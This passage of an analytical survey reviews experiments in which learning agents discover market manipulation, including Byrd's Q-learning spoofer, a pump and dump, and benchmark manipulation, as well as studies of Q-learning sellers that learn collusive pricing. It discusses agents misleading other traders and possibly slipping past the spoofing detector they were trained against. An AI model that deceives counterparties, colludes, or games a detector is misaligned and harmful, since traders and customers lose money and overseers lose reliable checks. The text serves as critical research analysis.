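The spoofers in the previous section's models followed either a script or a calculated policy. Byrd used a Q-learning agent that started with no information about its market and had to learn a profitable way to trade by trial and error. Other researchers have also reported learned manipulation, through false orders or through real trades that push a price. In every case, the designers supplied part of what the manipulation required, through the actions available to the agent, its reward or the behaviour of the other traders, so a result shows less when they supplied more.

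### A stock trader that assembled a spoof

The simulated stock market in Byrd's experiment had 1,010 traders besides the experimental agent. Five hundred were zero-intelligence traders, and another 500 were value traders, who bought when the price was below their own valuation and sold when it was above. The last ten predicted short-term price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, so only they could be misled by a false order. Their messages took between 21 and 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while the experimental agent's took 33 nanoseconds, so the agent could withdraw an order long before anyone else could react to the same news. The other traders never changed strategy, regardless of their losses.

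Before training anything, Byrd wrote a conventional spoofer by hand and checked that it made money. He then wrote two fixed policies, one honest and one spoofing, using only the states and actions the learning agent would have. Both were profitable, so he knew the agent could profit by spoofing if it learned to.

Parts of the agent's state and action set are especially useful for spoofing. Its state also records whether the market has moved since it placed an unfilled order, and one of its six actions cancels old bids and posts new ones near the current price. Together these let it keep a false bid close to the best price. Byrd fixed the size of the waiting bids and their distance from the best bid, so the agent only had to learn when to place them.

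The first learner was a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell everything or do nothing. The unrestricted agent had all six actions. Neither received any hint about spoofing. Both explored by choosing actions with a probability that rose with their estimated value, so they tried poor actions less and less often. Each agent trained for ten market days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more. He ran the whole procedure ten times for each version of the restricted agent.

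The table shows average results per trader per day. It also includes two agents Byrd trained using a spoofing detector. The detector's score runs from 0 to 1, and the unrestricted agent's score of 0.755 is an average over all the order sizes Byrd tried.

| Experimental agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Nine slower order-book traders, each | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
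| Honest fixed policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 | $1,985 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 | −$14,827 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 | $2,123 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids of 1,500 shares | 0.755 | $120,997 | −$546,697 | −$101,012 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids of 2,500 shares | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 |
| Detector changes the choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 | −$12,070 |
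| Detector changes the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 | −$10,882 |

At its best, the unrestricted learner earned about 300 times as much as the restricted one and more than twice as much as the spoofing policy Byrd had written. It did so at the expense of the ten traders who read the order book, who together lost about $5.0 million a day when the bids were for 1,500 shares. The agent kept about 2.4 per cent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders, with the value traders gaining about $2,100 each and the zero-intelligence traders about $7,700.

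These bystanders may have gained because anyone can sell to a buyer who has been fooled into overpaying, which is how Wang and colleagues explained a similar pattern in their simulations. Byrd suggests instead that the order-book traders had been exploiting the bystanders and no longer could. That is less likely, because the order-book traders as a group lost money even against the honest agents, so there was little exploitation to end.

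Other traders' losses also kept growing after the agent's profit had peaked. When Byrd raised the bids from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, the profit fell by half while the order-book traders' combined losses rose to about $7.0 million. The spoofer's profit therefore badly understates the harm.

On rare days the unrestricted agent lost heavily. Byrd thinks other traders had filled its false bids, leaving it with stock it did not want. If so, the agent also meets the behavioural test for spoofing, since it was worse off when its misleading orders were filled. The main evidence that it spoofed is the detector score, along with profits and losses that resemble those of the scripted spoofers.

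### What the restricted agent shows

Byrd expected the restricted agent to be unable to spoof because it could not cancel orders, but none of its three actions let it place a waiting order in the first place. The comparison therefore shows that an agent without waiting orders does not spoof, which is close to true by definition. It does not show whether a ban on cancelling would be enough to prevent spoofing.

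*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, describes Byrd's agent as able to discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders." This fairly summarizes the two agents Byrd compared, but neither was an agent that could place limit orders and not cancel them. Such an agent would risk having its false bids filled, although the risk might be small if the bids sat behind a long queue. García Arenas's market maker could manipulate the market without a cancel action because its orders expired automatically.

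The restricted agent is also a poor measure of how much profit a trader gives up by not spoofing, because it could no longer use limit orders for their ordinary purpose of buying at a slightly lower price by waiting. It still earned $405 a day and lost money on only 5 per cent of days, with an average loss of $195 on those days, which shows that simple honest trading can be profitable in this market. An honest trader with all six actions might earn more.

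### Training with a spoofing detector

The two guided agents had all six actions and trained with a spoofing detector running. To build the detector, Byrd recorded 2.6 million sequences of twenty orders and cancellations in the simulated market, about 3 per cent of them from the scripted spoofer, and trained a neural network to distinguish these from the rest. The final version uses only whether each step was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. On sequences kept aside for testing, it missed one spoof and raised 36 false alarms.

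One guided agent had its rewards changed. Whenever it closed a position at a profit, Byrd replaced the profit with

profit × (1 − detector score),

so a gain of $1,000 with a score of 0.8 counted as only $200. This kind of penalty has to be nearly total to work here. If a spoof earns a hundred times as much as an honest trade, a score of 0.9 still leaves it ten times as attractive.

Before the other agent chose each action, Byrd added every possible next action in turn to the agent's recent history, scored the result with the detector, and multiplied the action's estimated value by (1 − detector score). If two actions have estimated values of 5 and 4, the exploration rule would normally pick the first about 73 per cent of the time. If the detector gives the first action a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0, the first action's value falls to 0.5 and its chance to about 3 per cent. When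 the estimated value is negative, however, the formula makes a suspicious action more likely, because multiplying −5 by 0.1 raises it to −0.5.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents achieved high profits "without learning to spoof". Their detector scores were far lower than the unrestricted agent's, and the rare heavy losses disappeared. But these agents were trained to keep that same detector's score low, so a low score is weak evidence that they did not spoof. The detector was also trained on only one designer's spoofer, and it ignores price and size. It may have learned the pattern in which that program placed and cancelled orders rather than what makes an order misleading.

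The profits and losses suggest the opposite. The guided agents earned about $20,000 and $22,000 a day, roughly fifty times as much as the restricted agent. Each of the nine slower order-book traders lost about 47 times as much against the guided agents as against the restricted one. The fastest order-book trader made about $2,000 a day against the honest agents but lost more than $10,000 a day against the guided ones. This looks like a smaller version of the spoofing results, with the same traders winning and losing.

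The explanation may be innocent, since a large bid from someone who really wants the shares also tilts the order book, and the order-book traders would react to it in the same way. Alternatively, the guided agents may have spoofed only occasionally. Their average score of 0.043 would be consistent with behaving like the unrestricted agent in about one sequence in seventeen and never in the rest. Byrd's averages cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a test on the frozen policies could, for example by filling some of the agents' waiting bids and checking whether they ended up worse off. Until someone runs such a test, the safer conclusion is that guidance made the agents much less disruptive, but it is unclear whether they stopped misleading other traders.

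Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors at once. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman found that spoofers can adapt to evade better detectors, but their spoofing becomes less effective as they do.

### Manipulation as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an earlier study, left much less for the agent to discover. It represents a trader's progress in a rising market as moves on a small grid. Each cell is a level of investment growth, and the trader tries to reach the best one by buying and selling two kinds of contract. One cell is blocked, representing a contract that is hard to buy because few people are selling. The trader can take honest actions, such as "buy", or manipulative ones, such as "manipulative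 buy", which represents an entire spoof. If the trader uses the manipulative buy at the blocked cell, the obstacle moves out of the way.

From one starting cell, the trader reaches the goal in two moves with manipulation and in four without it. The best policy predictably manipulates, and the researchers say they chose grids on which it could. They used value iteration, which computes the best policy from known rules, so no agent had to learn anything from experience. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) also note in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the earlier model assumed the mechanism of manipulation instead of having the agent learn it.

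The grid is more useful for studying what would deter a trader who already knows how to spoof. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective. Even when a spoof moved the obstacle only one time in ten, manipulative actions were still optimal in several cells, though in most of these an honest action in the same direction was equally good.

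In this model, the regulator catches and fines every manipulative action. If the regulator caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same average effect. The researchers found the same pattern for pinging, in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to find out whether hidden orders exist. Pinging was optimal at ordinary transaction costs but stopped being optimal when the cost rose to 4.91.

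### Pushing the price with real trades

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, did not give the trader a strategy. The trader followed a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable list. It started with 10,000 random lists, ran each in a simulated market, kept the 400 that earned most, and formed most of the next generation by recombining these and changing some instructions at random. Mizuta examined the best list after 1,500 generations, a total of 15 million simulated markets.

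The algorithm bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The price kept climbing for a while even though the algorithm bought little more, and it later sold its shares at the higher price. This is a pump and dump, carried out with real purchases and sales. The algorithm placed no waiting orders, so the strategy involved no spoofing or other quote-based manipulation.

The price kept climbing because of the 900 other traders. Each formed an expectation from the price's distance from the asset's fixed true value, its recent movements, and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight on recent movements from a range a hundred times as wide as the range for either of the others. Most of these traders therefore followed trends strongly and would continue a trend that another trader started. Mizuta did check that the simulated prices shared two statistical features with real ones, frequent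 extreme movements and periods of high volatility that tend to last.

Mizuta also ran the same search as a backtest, in which a strategy trades against a fixed record of past prices that do not respond to its trades. The best list in that test simply bought shares while they were cheap. This supports the earlier point about agents that train only on recordings of past trading.

Mizuta ran the full search only once. He considers that enough to show that such a discovery is possible, but a single run is little evidence of how often it would happen. Every simulated market also used the same random numbers, so the algorithm could fit its list of trades to the behaviour of those traders on that day, and the list cannot respond to a different market.

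In *Strategic trading and manipulation*, Deng and He built a market in which both informed and uninformed traders use Q-learning, whereas the victims in the preceding experiments cannot learn. Informed traders know the asset's current value, while uninformed traders know only an out-of-date one. Both choose from the same eleven actions: a market order or one of four limit orders to buy, the same five options to sell, or no trade. Returning to the market automatically cancels any order a trader left unfilled on the last visit.

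The uninformed traders learned to follow the trend by placing market orders to buy after another trader had done so, which is sensible when that trader may know more. The informed traders learned to exploit this behavior. When the price was slightly off its true value and they expected it to overshoot, they sometimes bought with a market order, although a cheaper limit order would normally have suited them better. This prompted the uninformed traders to buy, which made it easier for the informed traders to sell at a good price later.

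Deng and He call this both manipulative and collusive, because the first trader gives up some profit and informed traders who arrive later collect the gain. However, traders in the model can return many times, so the first trader may also be one of the later sellers, and self-interest could explain at least part of its behavior. More importantly, the uninformed traders kept following the trend even after learning in a market where others exploited this habit, though they earned less from it. As in the simulations of Wang and colleagues, the information was still worth using even though some of it was misleading.

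### A reward that includes the benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published number, such as a reference interest rate, that many contracts use to determine who pays whom. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) relied on figures that banks reported themselves, and several parties were convicted of manipulating it. Regulators and others then pressed for benchmarks based on actual trades. These are harder to manipulate, but a trader can still distort them by trading at artificial prices.

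Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated this with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator's total reward was

trading profit + contracts held × benchmark,

where the number of contracts was either 40 or −40. With 40 contracts the manipulator gains when the benchmark rises, and with −40 it gains when the benchmark falls.

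Suppose nine units trade at $100 and the manipulator pays $110 for a tenth. It overpays by $10, but this raises the average price from $100 to $101, so its 40 contracts gain $40 in total. The seller of the tenth unit gains $10, and the people on the other side of the contracts lose $40, although they may never have traded in this market.

The 2019 manipulator followed a script. It priced its orders like an ordinary zero-intelligence trader, then shifted those prices in the direction that helped its contracts. The researchers let it choose shifts of up to 5,000 in a market where the asset's average value was 100,000, and every setting had an equilibrium in which it chose 2,500. The manipulator lost money on its trades, the ordinary traders gained as a group, and outside parties who held the opposite contracts bore the losses.

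*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Overall, manipulation again reduced both the combined gains from trading and the manipulator's own trading profit, but its benchmark contracts more than made up for the lost profit.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes this as an agent that was trained to maximise profit and learned to manipulate a benchmark, "thereby misleading others about market conditions". But the designers put the benchmark directly into the reward, so influencing it was part of the task, and the agent had to learn only how to do so profitably. The other traders in the simulation used zero-intelligence strategies and held no benchmark contracts, so the agent did not need to deceive them. It misled those who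 relied on the benchmark elsewhere. That makes this form of manipulation hard to notice from inside the market, where most traders benefit from it.

### Buying slowly and selling fast

Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the other traders altogether and replaced them with a formula for how prices respond to a trade. Write v for the size of the trade, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Then

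new price = old price ± θ × |v|^δ + random noise,

price paid or received = old price + κ × v,

with a plus sign in the first line for a purchase and a minus sign for a sale. The first line is the permanent impact of the trade, which affects all later prices. The second contains its temporary impact, an extra cost on the trade itself. The researchers set θ at 0.0001, κ at 0.0003 and δ at 0.1, and gave the trader 21 steps in which to trade. It had to start and finish with no shares.

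The exponent δ makes manipulation possible. When δ is 0.1, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as much. Buying ten units one at a time therefore raises the price by ten times the effect of a single purchase, while selling all ten at once lowers it by only 1.26 times that effect. A trader can profit by buying slowly and selling fast, as long as the trades are small enough to keep the temporary cost low.

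For instance, a trader could buy 0.2 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.2 units in each of the last three. By the model's formula, the trader would gain 0.0025 on average from the price movements and lose 0.0015 to temporary costs, leaving a profit of 0.0010. If permanent impact were proportional to trade size (δ = 1) and the other numbers were unchanged, every such round trip would lose money. Here "price manipulation" means a round trip that makes a profit on average through its own effect on the price, and it involves no false orders.

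The learning agent used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method with two neural networks, one that chooses the size of the trade and one that estimates how good that choice is. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps each. The researchers compared it with a method that was given the correct form of the price formula but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 sample orders. They also compared it with two solutions that used the true values of these parameters, the best round trip with one buying speed and one selling speed, and a more flexible numerical solution.

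The table gives average profit over 1,000 test runs, in units of 0.0001. For the estimation method, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Medium volatility (0.003) | Low volatility (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated formula, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated formula, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
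| Two speeds, true values | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Flexible solution, true values | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At high volatility, no positive result was statistically distinguishable from zero. At medium volatility, the learning agent made a small but significant profit (p = 0.01) and beat the estimation method even when that method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the larger sample made the estimation method accurate enough to beat the learning agent.

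With equal amounts of data, the learning agent always outperformed the estimation method, largely because that method lost so much. A trader who underestimates κ will trade far too heavily and lose money, which probably explains some of these losses. The learning agent's significant result at medium volatility also reflects caution more than skill. The flexible solution earned five times as much on average, but its profits varied so much that, even over 1,000 runs, the result could have been luck.

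Tsaknaki and colleagues present this as an agent that discovers manipulation while maximising its reward. However, the reward it trained on differs from the money it made. A trader's cash falls when it buys and rises when it sells, so the cash flow in each step is roughly −(price × v) − κv². The training reward was

price × v − κv²,

which credits the agent with the price when it buys and charges it when it sells. The researchers themselves calculate that the action with the highest immediate reward is always a purchase. Sure enough, the agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, as the rule about finishing with no shares required. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first instead.

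Under the market formula, buying slowly and selling fast is as profitable on average as selling slowly and buying back fast, so the agent's choice of direction came from the reward. The setup also supplied much of the strategy's shape, because it rewarded trading in one direction and then forced a closing trade, which produces the slow start and fast finish that is profitable under the price formula. The agent still had to find a suitable trade size. By the model's formula, buying steadily for 20 steps and then selling in a single trade can earn at most about 0.0005 on average, which matches the agent's profit at medium and low volatility.

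The version with the reversed sign is close to the true cash flow, and it produced the mirror image of the same pattern, with trades of about the same size. It supports the researchers' claim better than the version they tested for profit, and testing it for profit too would be a simple way to strengthen the result.

### How much the designers supplied

The experiments do not show how often spoofing arises among trading agents, although *The Agentic Regulator* concludes from the research that it "arises often", whether or not anyone intends it. Some of the studies behind that conclusion, including those of Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues, used scripted spoofers. Byrd's is the only experiment in this section in which an agent put together a spoof from separate orders by trial and error, and he had already checked that his market would reward one.

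*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) studied a trading agent that also controls a language model and uses it to post on a social media feed that other traders read. Such an agent could mislead those traders without placing an order.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What the agent or search found |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Separate buy, sell, wait and cancel actions; the size of waiting bids; a large speed advantage; traders who always trust the order book | When to place, move and cancel bids so that they work as a spoof |
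| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | A complete spoof as a single action, and its effect on the market | In which situations to use it, by calculation from known rules |
| Mizuta | Buy, sell or do nothing; traders who strongly follow trends | A pump and dump for one particular simulated market |
| Deng and He | Market and limit orders; better information for some traders | On one side, following the trend; on the other, setting off a trend to sell into it |
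| Shearer and Rauterberg | A reward that rises or falls with the benchmark | How to trade at a loss and gain more from the benchmark |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A price formula that makes round trips profitable; a compulsory closing trade; a reward that fixes the direction | Trades small enough for the round trip to make a profit |

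## Q-learning sellers in simulated price competition

Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents had to discover more for themselves than the agents in most of the trading experiments. Each seller could only choose a price and had no model of demand. Earlier researchers, including Waltman and Kaymak in 2008, had also made Q-learning programs compete, but they mostly reported how high prices or profits rose. Calvano and colleagues also examined the policies their agents used to set prices.

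### The market and its two indices

In each round, customers buy from one of two sellers or buy nothing. The share of customers who choose seller 1 follows the logit formula, a standard way to model choices between similar products:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of each product. The number 0.25 sets how different the products seem to customers. If it were close to zero, almost every buyer would choose the cheaper product. The final 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

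Suppose both sellers charge 1.775. The exponent is (2 − 1.775)/0.25 = 0.9, and e^0.9 is about 2.46. Each seller therefore gets 2.46/(2.46 + 2.46 + 1), or 41.6 per cent, of customers and earns 0.775 × 0.416 = 0.322. The same calculation at the competitive and monopoly prices gives the other rows of the table.

| Price charged by both | Customers per seller | Profit per seller | Price index | Profit index |
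|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1% | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.775 | 41.6% | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.865 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5% | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

A price of 1.775 is two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price of 1.925, but it gives sellers almost seven-eighths of the corresponding increase in profit. This is because profit hardly changes near its maximum. As the price rises from 1.775 to 1.925, sellers lose nearly as much from departing customers as they gain from the higher price.

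Papers that describe very similar results can report quite different numbers because some use a profit index and others a price index. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit index of 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and report an average price index of 0.67, with an average price of 1.775. If every pair had charged that price, the profit index would have been 0.865. One would expect a somewhat lower average when prices differ between pairs and between the sellers in a pair, because profit falls on both sides of its peak.

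The price index better reflects what customers lose. By the usual welfare formula for logit demand, a price rise from 1.473 to 1.775 costs customers about 70 per cent of what full monopoly pricing would. They lose about 0.27 per round, more than the sellers' combined gain of 0.20, because some customers stop buying altogether.

### How the sellers learned

Each seller could choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that runs from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state consisted of both sellers' prices in the previous round, so there were 225 states and, with 15 actions in each, 3,375 cells in each seller's table. The discount factor was 0.95. Each cell started at the value its action would have if the rival chose prices at random forever.

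Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 speeds at which exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They examined one combination in detail, with a learning rate α of 0.15 and an exploration parameter β of 0.000004. With that β, a seller picks its price at random in 67 per cent of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in about 2 per cent after a million. Random exploration alone visits each cell of the seller's Q-table about 20 times on average.

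A session ended when each seller's best action in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or after a billion rounds if that never happened. Nearly all sessions settled, taking from about 400,000 rounds with little exploration to several million with a lot. The average at the midpoint of the parameter ranges was 850,000 rounds. Most of this time was spent waiting for exploration to die out.

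### Where prices settled

Across all 10,000 combinations, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices were almost always above the competitive level and rarely as high as the monopoly price. High profits therefore did not depend on a particular learning rate. However, both sellers in these runs used the same algorithm with the same settings.

In the combination studied in detail, the averages hide several kinds of outcome:

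| Final behaviour | Share of sessions | Average profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 28% | 0.87 |
| Each charges a different constant price | 37% | 0.86 |
| Prices repeat every two rounds | 24% | 0.85 |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 |

Some of the two-round cycles may come from the limited choice of prices, with the sellers alternating around a price that isn't on the list. The longer cycles look more like imperfect coordination.

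To check whether the sellers were making mistakes, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each seller's final policy. In about half the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response to each other at the prices they actually charged. Over all sessions, they fell short of the best response by an average of 0.2 per cent of discounted profit. The average shortfall was larger, at 1.8 per cent, in states the sellers did not normally reach, and the sellers almost never played a best response in every state.

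### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether retaliation kept prices high or the sellers had merely failed to learn. After training, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round while the other followed its learned policy, then let both follow their policies again.

In the most common outcome among sessions with equal, constant prices, both sellers settle at 1.78. By the demand formula, the most profitable permitted cut from there is to 1.62, which raises the seller's profit for that round from 0.322 to about 0.354. In the next round, the rival cuts its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The seller that made the first cut, now following its own policy again, also charges a low price, on average just above its rival's. Both sellers then raise their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds.

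The episode costs the price-cutter 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream of future profits is worth 20 rounds' profit, so the loss amounts to 60 to 80 per cent of one round's profit. The cut itself had brought in an extra 10 per cent of one round's profit. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme. Their evidence includes the cost of cutting prices and the price-cutter's own behaviour. Its rival was still charging 1.78 in the round of the cut, yet the price-cutter charged a low price as soon as it regained control. In their view, it must have anticipated the price war.

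They also point to what happens after a small cut. If one seller is forced to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both charge about 1.55 in the next round, far below the forced price. We would not expect a system that simply drifts back to its resting point to move further away first. This is a good argument against a smooth drift, but Q-learning learns each cell of its table separately, so a learned policy need not be smooth.

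The size of the price cut made little difference to the response. When the researchers forced one seller's price from 1.78 down to either 1.43 or 1.74, the rival responded with about 1.54 and the price-cutter with between 1.55 and 1.58. This resembles a fixed routine for restarting cooperation more than a penalty matched to the size of the cut. It also differs from the rule in the earlier arithmetic example, under which a seller who sees a price cut charges the competitive price from then on. Calvano and colleagues never found such a permanent punishment. Exploration would eventually have triggered it, and the sellers would then have been stuck at low prices until further exploration happened to free them.

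Across the full set of learning rates and exploration speeds, the combinations with harsher price wars also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This is the strongest statistical support for the punishment reading. But better learning could produce both the harsher price wars and the higher profits, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

In 92 per cent of sessions, the sellers eventually returned to their usual prices from all 225 states, including those where both had cut prices. Calvano and colleagues conclude that cooperation is robust, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that sellers who return from every state would also return after a disturbance that nobody needed to punish.

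### Without memory or patience

If threats support the high prices, prices should fall when sellers cannot make threats. Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory of past prices, and the profit index fell almost to the competitive level. They also made the sellers less patient by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, and the profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.16.

Even a score of 0.16 overstates the remaining collusion, because the competitive price of 1.473 is not among the 15 permitted prices. Two sellers who both chose the next permitted price above it would already score 0.12.

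This result separates these sellers from Waltman and Kaymak's, whose output restrictions grew when they had no memory and no concern for the future. But the discount factor also affects how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, which makes the result harder to interpret. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor below 0.35, the profit index rose slightly again, although less patient sellers should find collusion harder. They attribute the rise to poorer learning. Lowering the discount factor might also reduce prices through its effect on learning, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.16 may not be due entirely to weaker threats.

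### More sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Change to the two-seller market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
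| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 permitted prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

In theory, collusion is harder with more competitors, and the profit index did fall as sellers were added. But each extra seller also multiplies the number of states. The table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to explore and lowered the learning rate, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. Part of the fall with a third seller was therefore due to unfinished learning. The result with 100 prices may also partly reflect unfinished learning.

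Economists often expect unequal costs to obstruct collusion, because sellers must settle how to divide the gains as well as how high to set prices. In these simulations, the sellers reached a division that favoured the less efficient one. To maximise joint profit, the lower-cost seller would have to serve more of the market, and the other would have to give up sales without compensation. The sellers could not make side payments, which explains at least part of the lower joint profit.

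Random entry disrupted collusion the most. An entrant stayed for an average of either 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, depending on the version. The price wars that still occurred were mild, and a price cut was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. All the sellers played best responses at their usual prices in fewer than 10 per cent of sessions. Profits remained well above the competitive level, but they are therefore weaker evidence of a reward-punishment scheme than those in the basic market.

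The profit index stayed above 0.70 for all the starting table values the researchers tried. It was highest, with profits close to the monopoly level, when every cell began with the same large number and the sellers did no random exploration. Each disappointing result then lowered one cell and led the seller to try another action.

### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

If a round lasted five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take about eight years. Profits start to rise well before the policies settle, but a company would still bear the cost of years of largely random prices. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar earned 100 rounds from now is worth less than a cent today, so a seller would place practically no value on profits that arrive after training. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, makes this objection and concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria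 only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

Companies could train their software in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, although their rematching experiment found that what a seller learns with one rival is of little immediate use with another. Faster learning methods weaken the objection about slow learning more directly. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used deep reinforcement learning and let sellers choose any price instead of one from a short list. Under reasonable assumptions about how long a round lasts, prices became collusive about as quickly as observations of real markets would suggest. Frick also found reward-punishment schemes. Slow learning therefore limits how far the Q-learning results apply to deployed software, but it is not a general protection against collusion.

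### Sellers who take turns

Calvano and colleagues had both sellers set prices simultaneously. Real pricing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same time, so Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two sellers take turns. Each price stands for two rounds, and the rival can respond halfway through. A seller's state contains only its rival's current price, which is enough for retaliation because a price cut is still in force when the rival responds.

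The products in Klein's market are identical and cost nothing to make. All customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally if prices match, and total sales are 1 minus the lower price. In the basic version, the sellers choose among seven prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. If both charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125 per round.

When sellers take turns setting prices, charging just above cost forever is a poor strategy for a patient seller, because it can raise its price, wait for the rival to undercut it by one step, and earn more on the way down. Klein therefore compares the sellers' profits with those from a cycle of undercutting. One seller jumps to 4/6, the rival undercuts to 3/6, the first seller goes to 2/6, and they continue down to 0 before the next jump. In the round of the jump, customers still buy from the other seller at 0. The combined profits over the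 five rounds are 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, an average of 0.061 per seller per round. This is a higher benchmark than profit at the competitive price, where sellers of identical products earn little or nothing.

Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. Average profits ended above the benchmark. In 667 runs, the sellers reached what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the benchmark and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, they charged the monopoly price.

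Klein then forced a price cut in those 241 runs. Prices fell, the seller that made the cut lost more in the following rounds than it had gained, and prices returned to the monopoly level within a few rounds. The loss was certain in advance because Klein had selected runs in which no change of strategy could increase a seller's profit. In each run, prices jumped back to the monopoly level in a single step, but the average across runs rose gradually because the jumps happened at different times.

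With 25 permitted prices instead of seven, the sellers almost never reached an equilibrium. Their prices went through Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting started again. Klein notes that petrol prices in some cities move similarly. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but in each run the same seller always made the increase. That seller bore the cost of raising the price, while its rival undercut it and often earned at least half the monopoly profit.

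In theory, sellers in such a cycle should randomise over who raises the price first, since each would prefer the other to do it. Q-learning cannot randomise once exploration has ended, so the same seller always goes first and earns less. Usually only the more profitable seller was playing a best response, and the other had not learned a strategy that would have earned it more. So although these cycles are supracompetitive, they do not meet Klein's definition of a collusive equilibrium. A company that noticed its program always raised the price first would have a reason to replace it.

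An average price can hide all of this. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) points out that the usual averages hide a variety of distinct prices and cycles in a similar turn-taking market.

### Sellers who cannot see their rivals

A seller needs to notice a price cut before it can respond to one. In some markets, such as electricity, companies see the market price but not what each competitor did to cause it. The four economists behind the 2020 simulations studied this case in a follow-up, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the price is

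price = d − (output 1 + output 2),

where d, the strength of demand, is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Neither seller observes d or the other's output. Production is free. In the competitive outcome each produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average, and in the monopoly outcome each produces 75 and earns 11,250.

Suppose both sellers normally produce 80, and the price is 130. Demand may have been low (290 − 160 = 130), or it may have been high while the rival secretly produced 100 (310 − 180 = 130). A seller that ignores the low price gives its rival a reason to cheat, but one that reacts will sometimes start a price war when the rival hasn't cheated. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that sellers can still collude in such a market if a low price, whatever its cause, triggers a temporary price war.

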